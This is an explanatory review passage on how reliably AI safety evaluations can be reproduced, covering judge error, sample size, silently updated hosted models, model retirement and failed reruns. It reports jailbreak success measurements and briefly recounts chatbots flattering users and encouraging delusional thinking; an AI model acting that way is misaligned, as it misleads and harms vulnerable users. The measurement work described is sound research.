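False alarms matter more when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, then over 60 tries it will report at least one success for about 45% of requests even if the model never complies. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the apparent successes of such attacks by hand.

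All these comparisons score existing answers. To measure how the judge affects the search itself, researchers would have to repeat the search with each judge.

### Small samples and the case for tolerating noise

Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. In their simplest example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The estimated success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Shamsi and colleagues also drew 150 requests for their search.

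Comparing two models is harder still. If both have rates near 50% and each is tested on a separate sample of 150 requests, the difference must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, evaluators would need about 1,570 requests per model. Most public lists contain between 100 and 500, and researchers often use only part of a list. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and add that many researchers do not document how they chose the requests. Using the same requests for both models can reduce the number needed, but a second team can do this only if the first team publishes its list.

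Few papers report this uncertainty. Machado and colleagues examined 40 papers on language-model safety evaluation and found that only four used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate more deeply.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each request, so requiring large datasets would shut out many academic teams. A small test is enough when the effect is large, and one team demonstrated a very strong attack with 50 requests. For MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with more than 15,000 questions, the score on a carefully chosen set of 100 can closely approximate the full score. Judges are imperfect but improving, and no definition of harm will cover every case. Image generation also advanced quickly while researchers disputed its metrics.

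These are good reasons to keep running small studies, which support conclusions about large effects, such as the rise in Qwen 3 8B's danger score, much better than they support close rankings of optimisers. The MMLU result offers weaker support for small safety studies because MMLU is a capability test with fixed correct answers. Researchers would need separate evidence that a small set of harmful requests represents the full list, and a new attack could change which requests are difficult.

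### What a fixed model version leaves out

None of these experiments measures how a hosted model changes over time. Broadwater's evaluation took place in December 2025 and January 2026, and the paper states that the method does not model long-term drift. A thousand answers collected in one week give a precise estimate for that week, but the estimate may not hold if the provider later changes the model.

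The time between runs may even have affected the prompt comparison. Aali and colleagues took some baseline scores from HELM's public leaderboard when the model version and setup matched their own. If a provider changed its servers between the two runs but kept the model's name, any resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of the prompt.

Experiments with a fixed version show how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. If a team had measured Llama 2 at 22% in Machado and colleagues' setup and got 24% six months later, it would have no good evidence of a change. A rise to 40% would be too large to be run-to-run variation, but it could still come from a different judge or chat template. To attribute the rise to the model, the team would have to repeat the test at intervals with the same prompt, settings and judge.

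## Hosted models that change under the same name

A model's name identifies at most its weights, but other components also affect its answers. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, list system prompts, quantisation, guardrails and moderation among them. Different organisations may control these components, and each usually sees only its own. An evaluator who gets a new score under an old name may therefore be unable to tell which component changed.

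### What can change behind a name

The most visible change is to an alias, a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-audio-mini to new snapshots from December 2025. The earlier snapshots stayed available under their dated names, so a team that had recorded the date could keep using them. The alias chat-latest has changed more often. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and announced newer versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A team that tested it in early May and again in mid-October would have compared two models four updates apart.

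A provider can also add its own instructions to a request, such as the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt and found that a single change to another plausible date caused up to 32% of reproduced jailbreak successes to fail. The stored jailbreaks had been selected because they worked on one date, so almost any change to the prompt was likely to undo some of them, and the result doesn't show that models are safer on other dates. Safe prompts had not been selected this way, and plausible dates had no significant effect on how often models refused them. A frozen-prompt rerun does use selected prompts, so it could score lower if the provider inserts the current date.

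Safety filters can change an evaluation's result without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on GPT-6 Astra that checks the model's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. If a provider made such a monitor stricter, an evaluation would record less harm from the same model.

Hosts can also quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Beyer and colleagues showed in a test with 8-bit weights that this can change an attack's success rate. Hosts also change their serving software, which can alter some answers even at temperature 0. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that "Model and model weights are unchanged". In its note, OpenAI did not mention any comparison of answers before and after the change.

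Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and a routing service such as OpenRouter chooses among them. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests on host A and 25% on host B, because B uses a different chat template. If the router sends 80% of requests to A and the rest to B, the measured rate is 13%. If it later sends 80% to B, the rate rises to 22%, even though neither host has changed anything.

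### What providers promise

*Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine providers, collected some of their statements about general model names. The table lists these alongside the providers' statements about fixed names.

| Provider | Fixed name | General name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No updates to weights or configuration, but the infrastructure can change | Aliases "update over time" |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | The alias "always points to the latest stable model" |
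| OpenAI | Dated snapshots for users who need the previous model | chat-latest "will be regularly updated" |

Anthropic's promise about model changes is the most specific, while Google's includes the word "usually", which allows exceptions. DeepSeek used the general name deepseek-chat for a series of different systems over 19 months.

Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety metrics, and six compare the safety of successive versions. According to *Silent Updates*, these results lack "binding", which apparently means a link between a published evaluation and the exact system that users reach under a name. Without that link, a reader can't tell whether a published refusal rate still describes the current model.

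### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the best-known study of changes in hosted models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test safety, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every reply by hand. They then repeated the questions with a jailbreak prompt popular online.

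| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak prompt | 100% | 96% |

Both of GPT-4's falls are far too large to be chance, so the study is good evidence that GPT-4 became more cautious. GPT-3.5's changes are much less certain. In an exact test that treats the two sets of replies as independent, the p-value is about 0.10 for the rise from 2 to 8 answers and about 0.12 for the fall from 100 to 96. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 became less cautious.

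Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so they measured the change that users of a general name such as gpt-3.5-turbo experienced when OpenAI moved it from one snapshot to the next. They did not observe a model changing under a fixed name.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a change in capability. Some of Chen and colleagues' own results illustrate this. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, and once the team removed them, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers also fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version scored about 50% by calling almost every number composite. Much of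 the March version's lead came from working step by step when asked, which the June version no longer did. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

The objection applies differently to safety evaluations because refusing is itself a behaviour. GPT-4 did answer fewer sensitive questions in June, but it had not lost the ability to answer them, since the jailbreak prompt raised its answer rate from 5% to 31%.

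More frequent tests can narrow down when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found two notable shifts, one between March and April and the other between June and July. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The team suspected a new version but could not confirm this from the scores alone.

### The best prompt can change with the model

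Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied toxicity detection, in which a model labels a comment as toxic or non-toxic. The task is close to that of a judge in a safety evaluation. They tested four prompts on five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023, using two datasets. They counted every move from an older model to a newer one as an update, which gave 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 59% of them.

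One of these updates was silent for anyone using the name gpt-3.5-turbo. On a set of 1,000 online comments, it had opposite effects on two of the prompts:

| Prompt | March 2023 snapshot | June 2023 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 76.7% | 67.1% |
| Simple instruction with two worked examples | 73.3% | 77.4% |

An optimiser choosing between these two prompts would have picked the simple one in March and the one with examples in June. Rerunning the simple prompt in June would have shown a large loss of accuracy, although the newer model could do slightly better than the old one with the prompt that included examples.

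Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9% accuracy, higher than any prompt in the study. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments. On the other dataset, 174 discussions from GitHub, the same update raised the simple prompt's accuracy by about 1 point and lowered the other prompt's by 4. Chance could explain changes of that size in such a small sample.

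Ma and colleagues also found that, for 64% of the labels that went from right to wrong, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs at temperature 0.7. Most of the new errors were therefore not borderline cases decided by random variation between runs.

### Safety tests repeated in 2025 and 2026

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent case in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which repeats part of SpiralBench, a test of whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. In the test, one model plays a troubled or credulous user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then grades the chatbot's replies for negative behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as suggesting outside help. The team compared their results from early October 2025 with the benchmark's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts.

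In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed, while the results for chatgpt-4o-latest stayed about the same. A fault in the benchmark or the judge would probably have affected both models, so the stable results for chatgpt-4o-latest make it more likely that gpt-5-chat-latest itself changed.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size. Two research assistants who graded the October conversations found about 2.6 times as much positive as negative behaviour, well short of ten times. Access to the model may also have differed, since Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter and describe SpiralBench as using each provider's own interface.

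OpenAI described gpt-5-chat-latest as the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so it had never promised that the model would stay the same. Its changelog lists no update to gpt-5-chat-latest between the two tests, and a researcher who followed it in autumn 2025 would have had no warning that the August results were out of date. OpenAI did announce updates to the models behind several such names in 2026.

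Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between GPT-4o accessed through the API and through the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents them as the same model. Its negative-behaviour score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the website, which may add instructions, filters or tools. Repeating an evaluation through one interface therefore can't confirm a result from the other.

Updates to Gemini 2.5 Pro also interrupted work on *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an evaluation of whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics. The available version changed twice while the team was designing the evaluation. They compared the March and May 2025 previews with the June release. The May preview attempted persuasion on extreme topics very often, and the June release did so much less often. A paper that named only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could have reported either result. These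 releases were dated, unlike the change in gpt-5-chat-latest, so an evaluator could at least record which one they had tested.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports large shifts in safety-related behaviour in hosted models whose names had not changed. Same-day repeats agreed closely, but the comparisons over longer periods also involved different scripts or wording, so they cannot show that time caused the shifts.

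### Comparing hosts with the published weights

For open-weight models, researchers can compare a host's answers with those of the original weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a stored copy of the model, about ten times each, and measures how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then combines three averages:

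> distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, so the distance will be close to zero. For example, if answers match at 30% of positions within the reference set, 34% within the host's set, and 29% between the sets, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. The tester can check whether chance could produce a distance this large by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

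In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one model on one host, covering four Llama models and nine companies. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and added 20 coding prompts and 20 general instructions for the two smallest models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full and 16-bit precision, and counted it as different only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints did: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

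The other 20 endpoints may also have differed. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change. It was weaker when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it had to for the hosted models. Three endpoints passed on the Wikipedia passages but failed on coding or general instructions. None of the prompt sets tested responses to harmful requests, so an endpoint could pass on all three sets and still refuse more or less often than the original.

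The test measures whether answers differ, not whether they are worse or less safe, so an evaluator would still have to measure harm directly. On the coding task, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation.

The same method works for a closed model if the evaluator uses the host's earlier answers as the reference. Gao and colleagues' audits each cost less than $1, so regular checks need not be expensive. Such a check can show that the answers have changed since the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the model the provider advertised.

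*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three services, using prompts that included two lists of harmful requests. One service's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts used.

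*Token Arena* (2026) continuously scores endpoints on 1,024 fixed prompts by comparing their token probabilities with those from the model's developer. A score of at least 99.5 out of 100 counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as "quantized or modified". These labels are based on the size of the difference, so a low score could also come from a change in serving software.

Quantised or substituted models can be hard to detect from their outputs. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier applied to Gao and colleagues' data recognised quantised versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on those of the 8-billion-parameter model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites another study that found output-based checks unreliable when a host quantises a model or substitutes a different one for only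 some requests.

### Changes that providers have disclosed

Providers sometimes explain a change after users notice it. Kirgis and colleagues recount that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users so much that many complained, and that OpenAI withdrew it after a week. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week would have measured behaviour that no one could reproduce a month later. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in the preceding weeks.

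A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from outside. If it raises the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 40% on one request in 20, the overall rate rises only to 21%. An ordinary evaluation would miss a change that small.

OpenAI has also fixed bugs in its models without renaming them. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In March 2026, it had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 and told users no action was needed. Most harmful-request lists contain only text, so these bugs probably did not affect evaluations that use them.

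A company's account of a fault in its hosted model is strong evidence that a change happened, because companies have little reason to invent faults. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because the company decides what to disclose.

### Telling a change from noise

Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests to a hosted model and the judge marks 20 answers as harmful. Three months later the count is 31. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the team can calculate

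> *z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of answers in each test. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

| Answers in each test | Harmful before | Harmful after | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 31 | 1.8 |
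| 400 | 80 | 124 | 3.6 |

The rates are the same in both rows, but only the larger test gives good evidence of a change. The team could reach 400 answers by sending 400 different requests or by sending the same 100 four times. Repeating the requests gives evidence only about those 100, while using 400 different requests gives more evidence about harmful requests in general.

The formula treats the two tests as independent samples. If both used the same requests, the team can do better by counting how many answers changed in each direction:

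> *z* = (newly harmful − newly safe) / √(newly harmful + newly safe)

A rise from 20 to 31 harmful answers could consist of 25 newly harmful answers and 14 newly safe ones, which again gives a *z* of 1.8. It could also consist of 13 newly harmful and 2 newly safe, which gives 2.8. The second pattern is stronger evidence because fewer answers became safe. The team can tell these cases apart only if it kept the verdict for each request.

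Neither formula shows how much a particular pipeline varies when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends measuring this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with their opinion questions. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of them in June than in March, but two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% or 7.0%, so most of the change came from the difference between versions.

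A single rerun is weak evidence that a hosted model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, and the next day's version failed one. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. But if the model writes a passing function 90% of the time, a pass followed by a failure will happen 9% of the time even without a change.

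Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team reran 12 frozen prompts, one for each combination in Shamsi and colleagues' study, and nothing had changed, it would still have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference, assuming the comparisons are independent.

A result of "no change" needs a margin of error. If a team runs the same evaluation twice and counts 20 harmful answers out of 100 each time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±11 percentage points. With 400 answers per run and the same rate of harmful answers, it is about ±5.5 points. Kaplan asks researchers to state how large a change their test could have missed. He also found that an overall score can hide a change. Fine-tuning two open-weight models on harmful advice made them more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but in a preliminary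 run the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not move.

### Why a clear difference does not identify its cause

The rise from 20% to 31% is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 3.6), but the test does not show what caused it. The cause could be a change by the provider or the router, a hosted judge that has become stricter, or a DSPy upgrade that changed the text sent.

The timing of a score change can suggest a cause without proving it. If the score rises in the week that a provider announces faster servers, the new servers are a likely cause, but the provider could also have changed a filter that week without announcing it. The pattern of answers may not identify the cause either. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the classifier that detected quantisation so well on the larger Llama model correctly identified which of nine providers had produced an answer only 13% of the time,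 compared with 11% for guessing.

Kaplan's experiments show that switching a model's reasoning on or off can hide or reveal a change in its weights. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same whether all of the advice was correct or up to three-quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. If a provider shortened a model's reasoning to save money, an evaluator might see a sudden rise in harmful answers and attribute it to new weights, when the weights had changed months earlier or not at all.

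With an open-weight model, the team can send the same prompts to a stored copy and score the answers with a stored judge. If the copy still gives 20% while the hosted model gives 31%, something in the hosting caused the difference. Only the provider can make this comparison for a closed model.

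## Retired models and attempts to rerun published studies

After a provider retires a model, a second team can no longer send it a frozen prompt or run a new search against it, unless another company still hosts it. The team can still re-score stored answers if the judge is available. How long a full rerun remains possible depends on the provider's retirement schedule.

### How much notice providers give

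| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example, from notice to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | gpt-5.3-codex: 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly only 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
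| Google, Gemini API | "Advance notice" of no stated length | None: the schedule lists shutdown dates but no notice dates |

OpenAI can shorten its six-month notice period when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its deprecation schedule does not include a reason for the shorter period.

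Anthropic used to give much more than its minimum notice before retiring some models. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days and Claude 2 had 181. All five of its retirement announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, so a team that starts planning a replication when the notice appears has about two months to finish it. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, so teams can plan further ahead. Claude Opus 4.1 retired on 5 August 2026, exactly one year after the date in its identifier.

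The shutdown dates in Google's Gemini API schedule are also the earliest possible ones, and preview models can be available only briefly. Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 March 2026 and listed its shutdown for 25 May, 83 days later. Google Cloud, a separate platform, announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and blocks new users one month before retirement. A team that wants to check another team's result may therefore lose access a month before the original team does.

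Google can also change a model's retirement date. Less than three weeks before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire on 2 October 2026, the company postponed its retirement to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Dates may also differ between Google's two platforms. According to a question on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, the Gemini API documentation listed no shutdown date for that model, while the cloud documentation listed 20 October 2026. If a paper names the model but not the platform, readers won't know which schedule applies.

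An old script can fail even when the model is still available. Anthropic removed temperature and two other sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. In that version, a request that includes any of these settings returns an error, whichever model it is for. To rerun an evaluation at temperature 0.7 on an older Claude model, a team has to use an earlier version of the API.

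### Stored prompts, evaluation tools and fine-tuned judges

Evaluators may also depend on a provider's tools. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close two of them on 30 November. One stored prompts on OpenAI's servers for developers to reuse, and the other, Evals, ran evaluations and graded the answers. As of 18 November, the closing date had not changed and Evals was already read-only. OpenAI advised users to move their prompts into their own code and their evaluations to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

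The closures matter most to teams that kept their only copy of a prompt or grader on OpenAI's servers. If a study's code refers to a stored prompt that the paper does not print, a frozen-prompt rerun is impossible once the prompt is gone. The same is true if a judge's instructions exist only in an Evals grader.

Fine-tuned models retire along with their base model. A team that fine-tuned GPT-4o mini as a judge will lose it on 14 January 2027, and a second team may be unable to fine-tune a replacement from the same base. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining fine-tuning customers can't create new jobs either.

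### Why providers retire models and what they keep

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that as a result "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". OpenAI presents retirement as a routine consequence of launching safer and more capable models. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, though this is probably too expensive for most academic teams.

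Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". This commitment does not let outside researchers rerun evaluations on retired models now. Even if Anthropic restored a model, the safety filters and serving software might differ from those in the original evaluation.

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich published a comment in *Nature Communications* in 2024 calling for new methods of retiring AI systems that would preserve history and help research. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had already withdrawn text-davinci-003, the model behind one of Johnson and Obradovich's published studies. Other researchers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could submit the prompts to the model again.

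### Retirement dates and published papers

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how soon after a paper's publication the language models it used were retired. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from January 2022 to March 2026. Using a program based on GPT-4o, they extracted from 61,077 abstracts the names of existing language models that the papers had applied to biomedical tasks. They then compared publication and retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

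| Type of mention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 6,936 | 77.7% |
| Model retired before publication or due to retire within two years of it | 3,715 | 41.6% |
| Model retired before publication | 256 | 2.9% |

The last row shows that some studies were already impossible to repeat on the original model when they were published. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, and 57 of the 172 papers that mention it came out after its retirement. Peer review alone can take up a large part of the time a model is available.

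The percentages, including the 41.6%, are shares of mentions rather than papers, so a paper that used three models counts three times. The 41.6% also excludes some mentions of models that are now gone. For example, a 2023 paper that used GPT-4 falls outside the two-year window, although it is no easier to rerun today than a 2025 paper that used the same model.

OpenAI's October announcement has also made the figure too low. Wolfrath and colleagues collected their retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o had none, so its 1,318 mentions did not count as at risk. If all of them now did, the share would be

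> (3,715 + 1,318) / 8,931 ≈ 56%

The true share is somewhat lower, because some of those papers appeared more than two years before the shutdown date. The study's own program for reading abstracts also used a snapshot due to shut down in January, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The team reached it through Microsoft's Azure platform, though, where the date may differ.

Safety researchers use many of the same hosted models, so the models in their papers are probably also retired soon after publication. The percentage, however, does not apply to safety evaluations. An evaluation may rely on a hosted judge and a hosted proposer that its abstract doesn't name, and a count from abstracts would then miss two of the models needed for a rerun. The count also left out generic names such as "ChatGPT" because they do not identify a model, and papers that are equally vague in the main text are among the hardest to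 repeat.

An abstract also can't show how much of a study other researchers can still check or repeat after a model is retired. They can re-score the models' answers if the team published them, and they can repeat most of a five-model comparison if only one of the models is unavailable.

Wolfrath and colleagues treated open-weight models, which made up 12.2% of mentions, as having no retirement date. This is right for a team that stores the weights, but one that uses the models through a hosting company can lose access to them as suddenly as to a commercial model.

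### A ranking of open models on a hosted service

Sarkar ranked eight open models on a single commercial host and later audited the ranking. The task was to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions, which a tool that treats prompts as programs may need to do. Sarkar sent each request between two and five times and measured how well each pair of lists agreed:

> agreement = parts in both lists / parts in either list

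If one list has eight parts and another has the same eight plus two more, the agreement is 8/10, or 0.8. The table gives each model's average and its status when Sarkar queried the host again on 17 August 2026.

| Model | Prompts | Agreement | Kept its rank | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | Withdrawn |
| gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | Withdrawn |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | Available |
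| ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | Withdrawn |
| gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | Available |
| minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | Available |
| qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | Withdrawn |
| gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | Available |

The fourth column comes from a resampling test. For each draw, Sarkar picked prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then scored and ranked every model again. Over 9,583 usable draws, gpt-oss:120b almost always came last, but the order of the top six was much less stable. The table is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model, but only weak evidence about which model was the most consistent.

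The results also depended on which round of testing Sarkar used for prompts with results from more than one. Using the round with the larger budget gave perfect agreement for 35 of 127 prompt-model pairs (28%). Using the earliest round gave 26 (20%) and changed the scores of four of the eight models. Both rules are reasonable, and Sarkar had at one stage used the earliest-round rule without recording it.

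Sarkar finished the measurements on 11 June 2026. The host withdrew four of the eight models on 15 July, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available. These include both models at the top of the ranking, so nobody can test more prompts on that host to find out which was more consistent.

An earlier version of the study described DeepSeek's models as inaccessible because deepseek-v3.1 had returned no successful answers. Sarkar later found that the testing program cut off any request after 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering can exceed that limit, so it is a likely cause. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not test the explanation because the host had retired the model.

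Much of the analysis survived because Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs. Sarkar could use them to recalculate how the lists differed, how accurate they were and how many runs the results took to settle, without calling a model. Average agreement scores alone would not have shown that about one in five of the parts that models claimed to have copied from a prompt matched none of the text marked in it, or that mistral-large-3 was more consistent but less accurate than ministral-3:8b.

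Even this archive has gaps. Sarkar added the option to save raw outputs partway through the study, so there are none for gpt-oss:20b.

Because the models are open, a second team could download gemma3:12b and repeat the task on its own computer. The team would learn whether those weights give consistent lists. A different result would not show that the original measurement was wrong, because Sarkar could not verify which weights the host had served, and the host's software may also have affected the answers.

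Sarkar's follow-up shows how model withdrawals make comparisons over time harder. It used prompts whose parts had no markings to test 11 models that the host still offered. Only four of those models had been in the first ranking, too few to tell whether the order held for the new prompts.

The study covers one host and one specialised task, so it cannot show how often evaluations lose their models this quickly.

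### Attempts to rerun software-engineering studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on how often reruns succeed. The researchers examined 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading 2024 conferences and tried to rerun those that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials.

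| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Papers with language-model experiments | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Appeared to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Provided code that the team could run | 5 |
| Gave partly reproducible results | 2 |
| Gave fully reproducible results | 0 |

Most of the papers that could not be rerun were ruled out before anyone ran any code. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 reported the temperature.

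The sample may make the field look slightly more reproducible than it is. Seventy-eight papers came from a general software-engineering conference, but the team picked the other seven, from a conference on automated software engineering, because they had badges for sharing their materials. However, Angermeir and colleagues did not ask the original researchers for help, and doing so might have let them run some of the 13 studies that they could not.

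They repeated each of the five runnable studies up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They counted an original value as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the values from their own runs.

| Task | Comparison with the original values |
|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | Neither of the two success rates within the new range |
| Summarising code | None within the new range |
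| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 within the new range |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds within the new range |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 within the new range, most others close |

The largest difference was in code translation. The original study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but in 15 new runs the average rate was never above 56%. This gap is far larger than the variation between the new runs. The cause is unclear because the original paper did not name its GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to assemble the software that ran the translated programs.

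In the summarising study, the original researchers found that adding certain information to the prompt improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's code summaries. In the rerun, probably on a newer snapshot, the additions still helped slightly with Java but made the Python and PHP summaries worse. Ma and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with their toxicity prompts.

A successful rerun can also be weak evidence. For one prompt in the study of security flaws, precision ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 new runs. The original value of 75.2% counts as reproduced, but so would almost any value between 53% and 81%.

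### Why the reruns failed

Angermeir and colleagues recorded the problems that they met in the 18 studies with apparently complete materials. Some studies had several.

| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files or other incomplete materials | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting package versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete documentation | 4 |
| Materials that would not run | 2 |
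| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| A discontinued outside service | 1 |

Model retirement rarely determined whether a study could be rerun. Of the five studies that had used retired models, the team could still run parts of two, and the other three each had at least one other problem. A retired model was not the only recorded obstacle in any of the 13 failed attempts. The original researchers could have prevented most of the other problems by testing their published materials on a clean computer.

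Retired models are likely to account for a larger share of failed reruns as studies age. A second team can sometimes fix faulty code or find old package versions years later, but it cannot restore a closed model that the provider has retired. Angermeir and colleagues worked on papers that were only about a year old. They used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo for at least four of their five reruns, and Wolfrath and colleagues list 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for both. If OpenAI kept to that date, nobody can now repeat those reruns on its platform.

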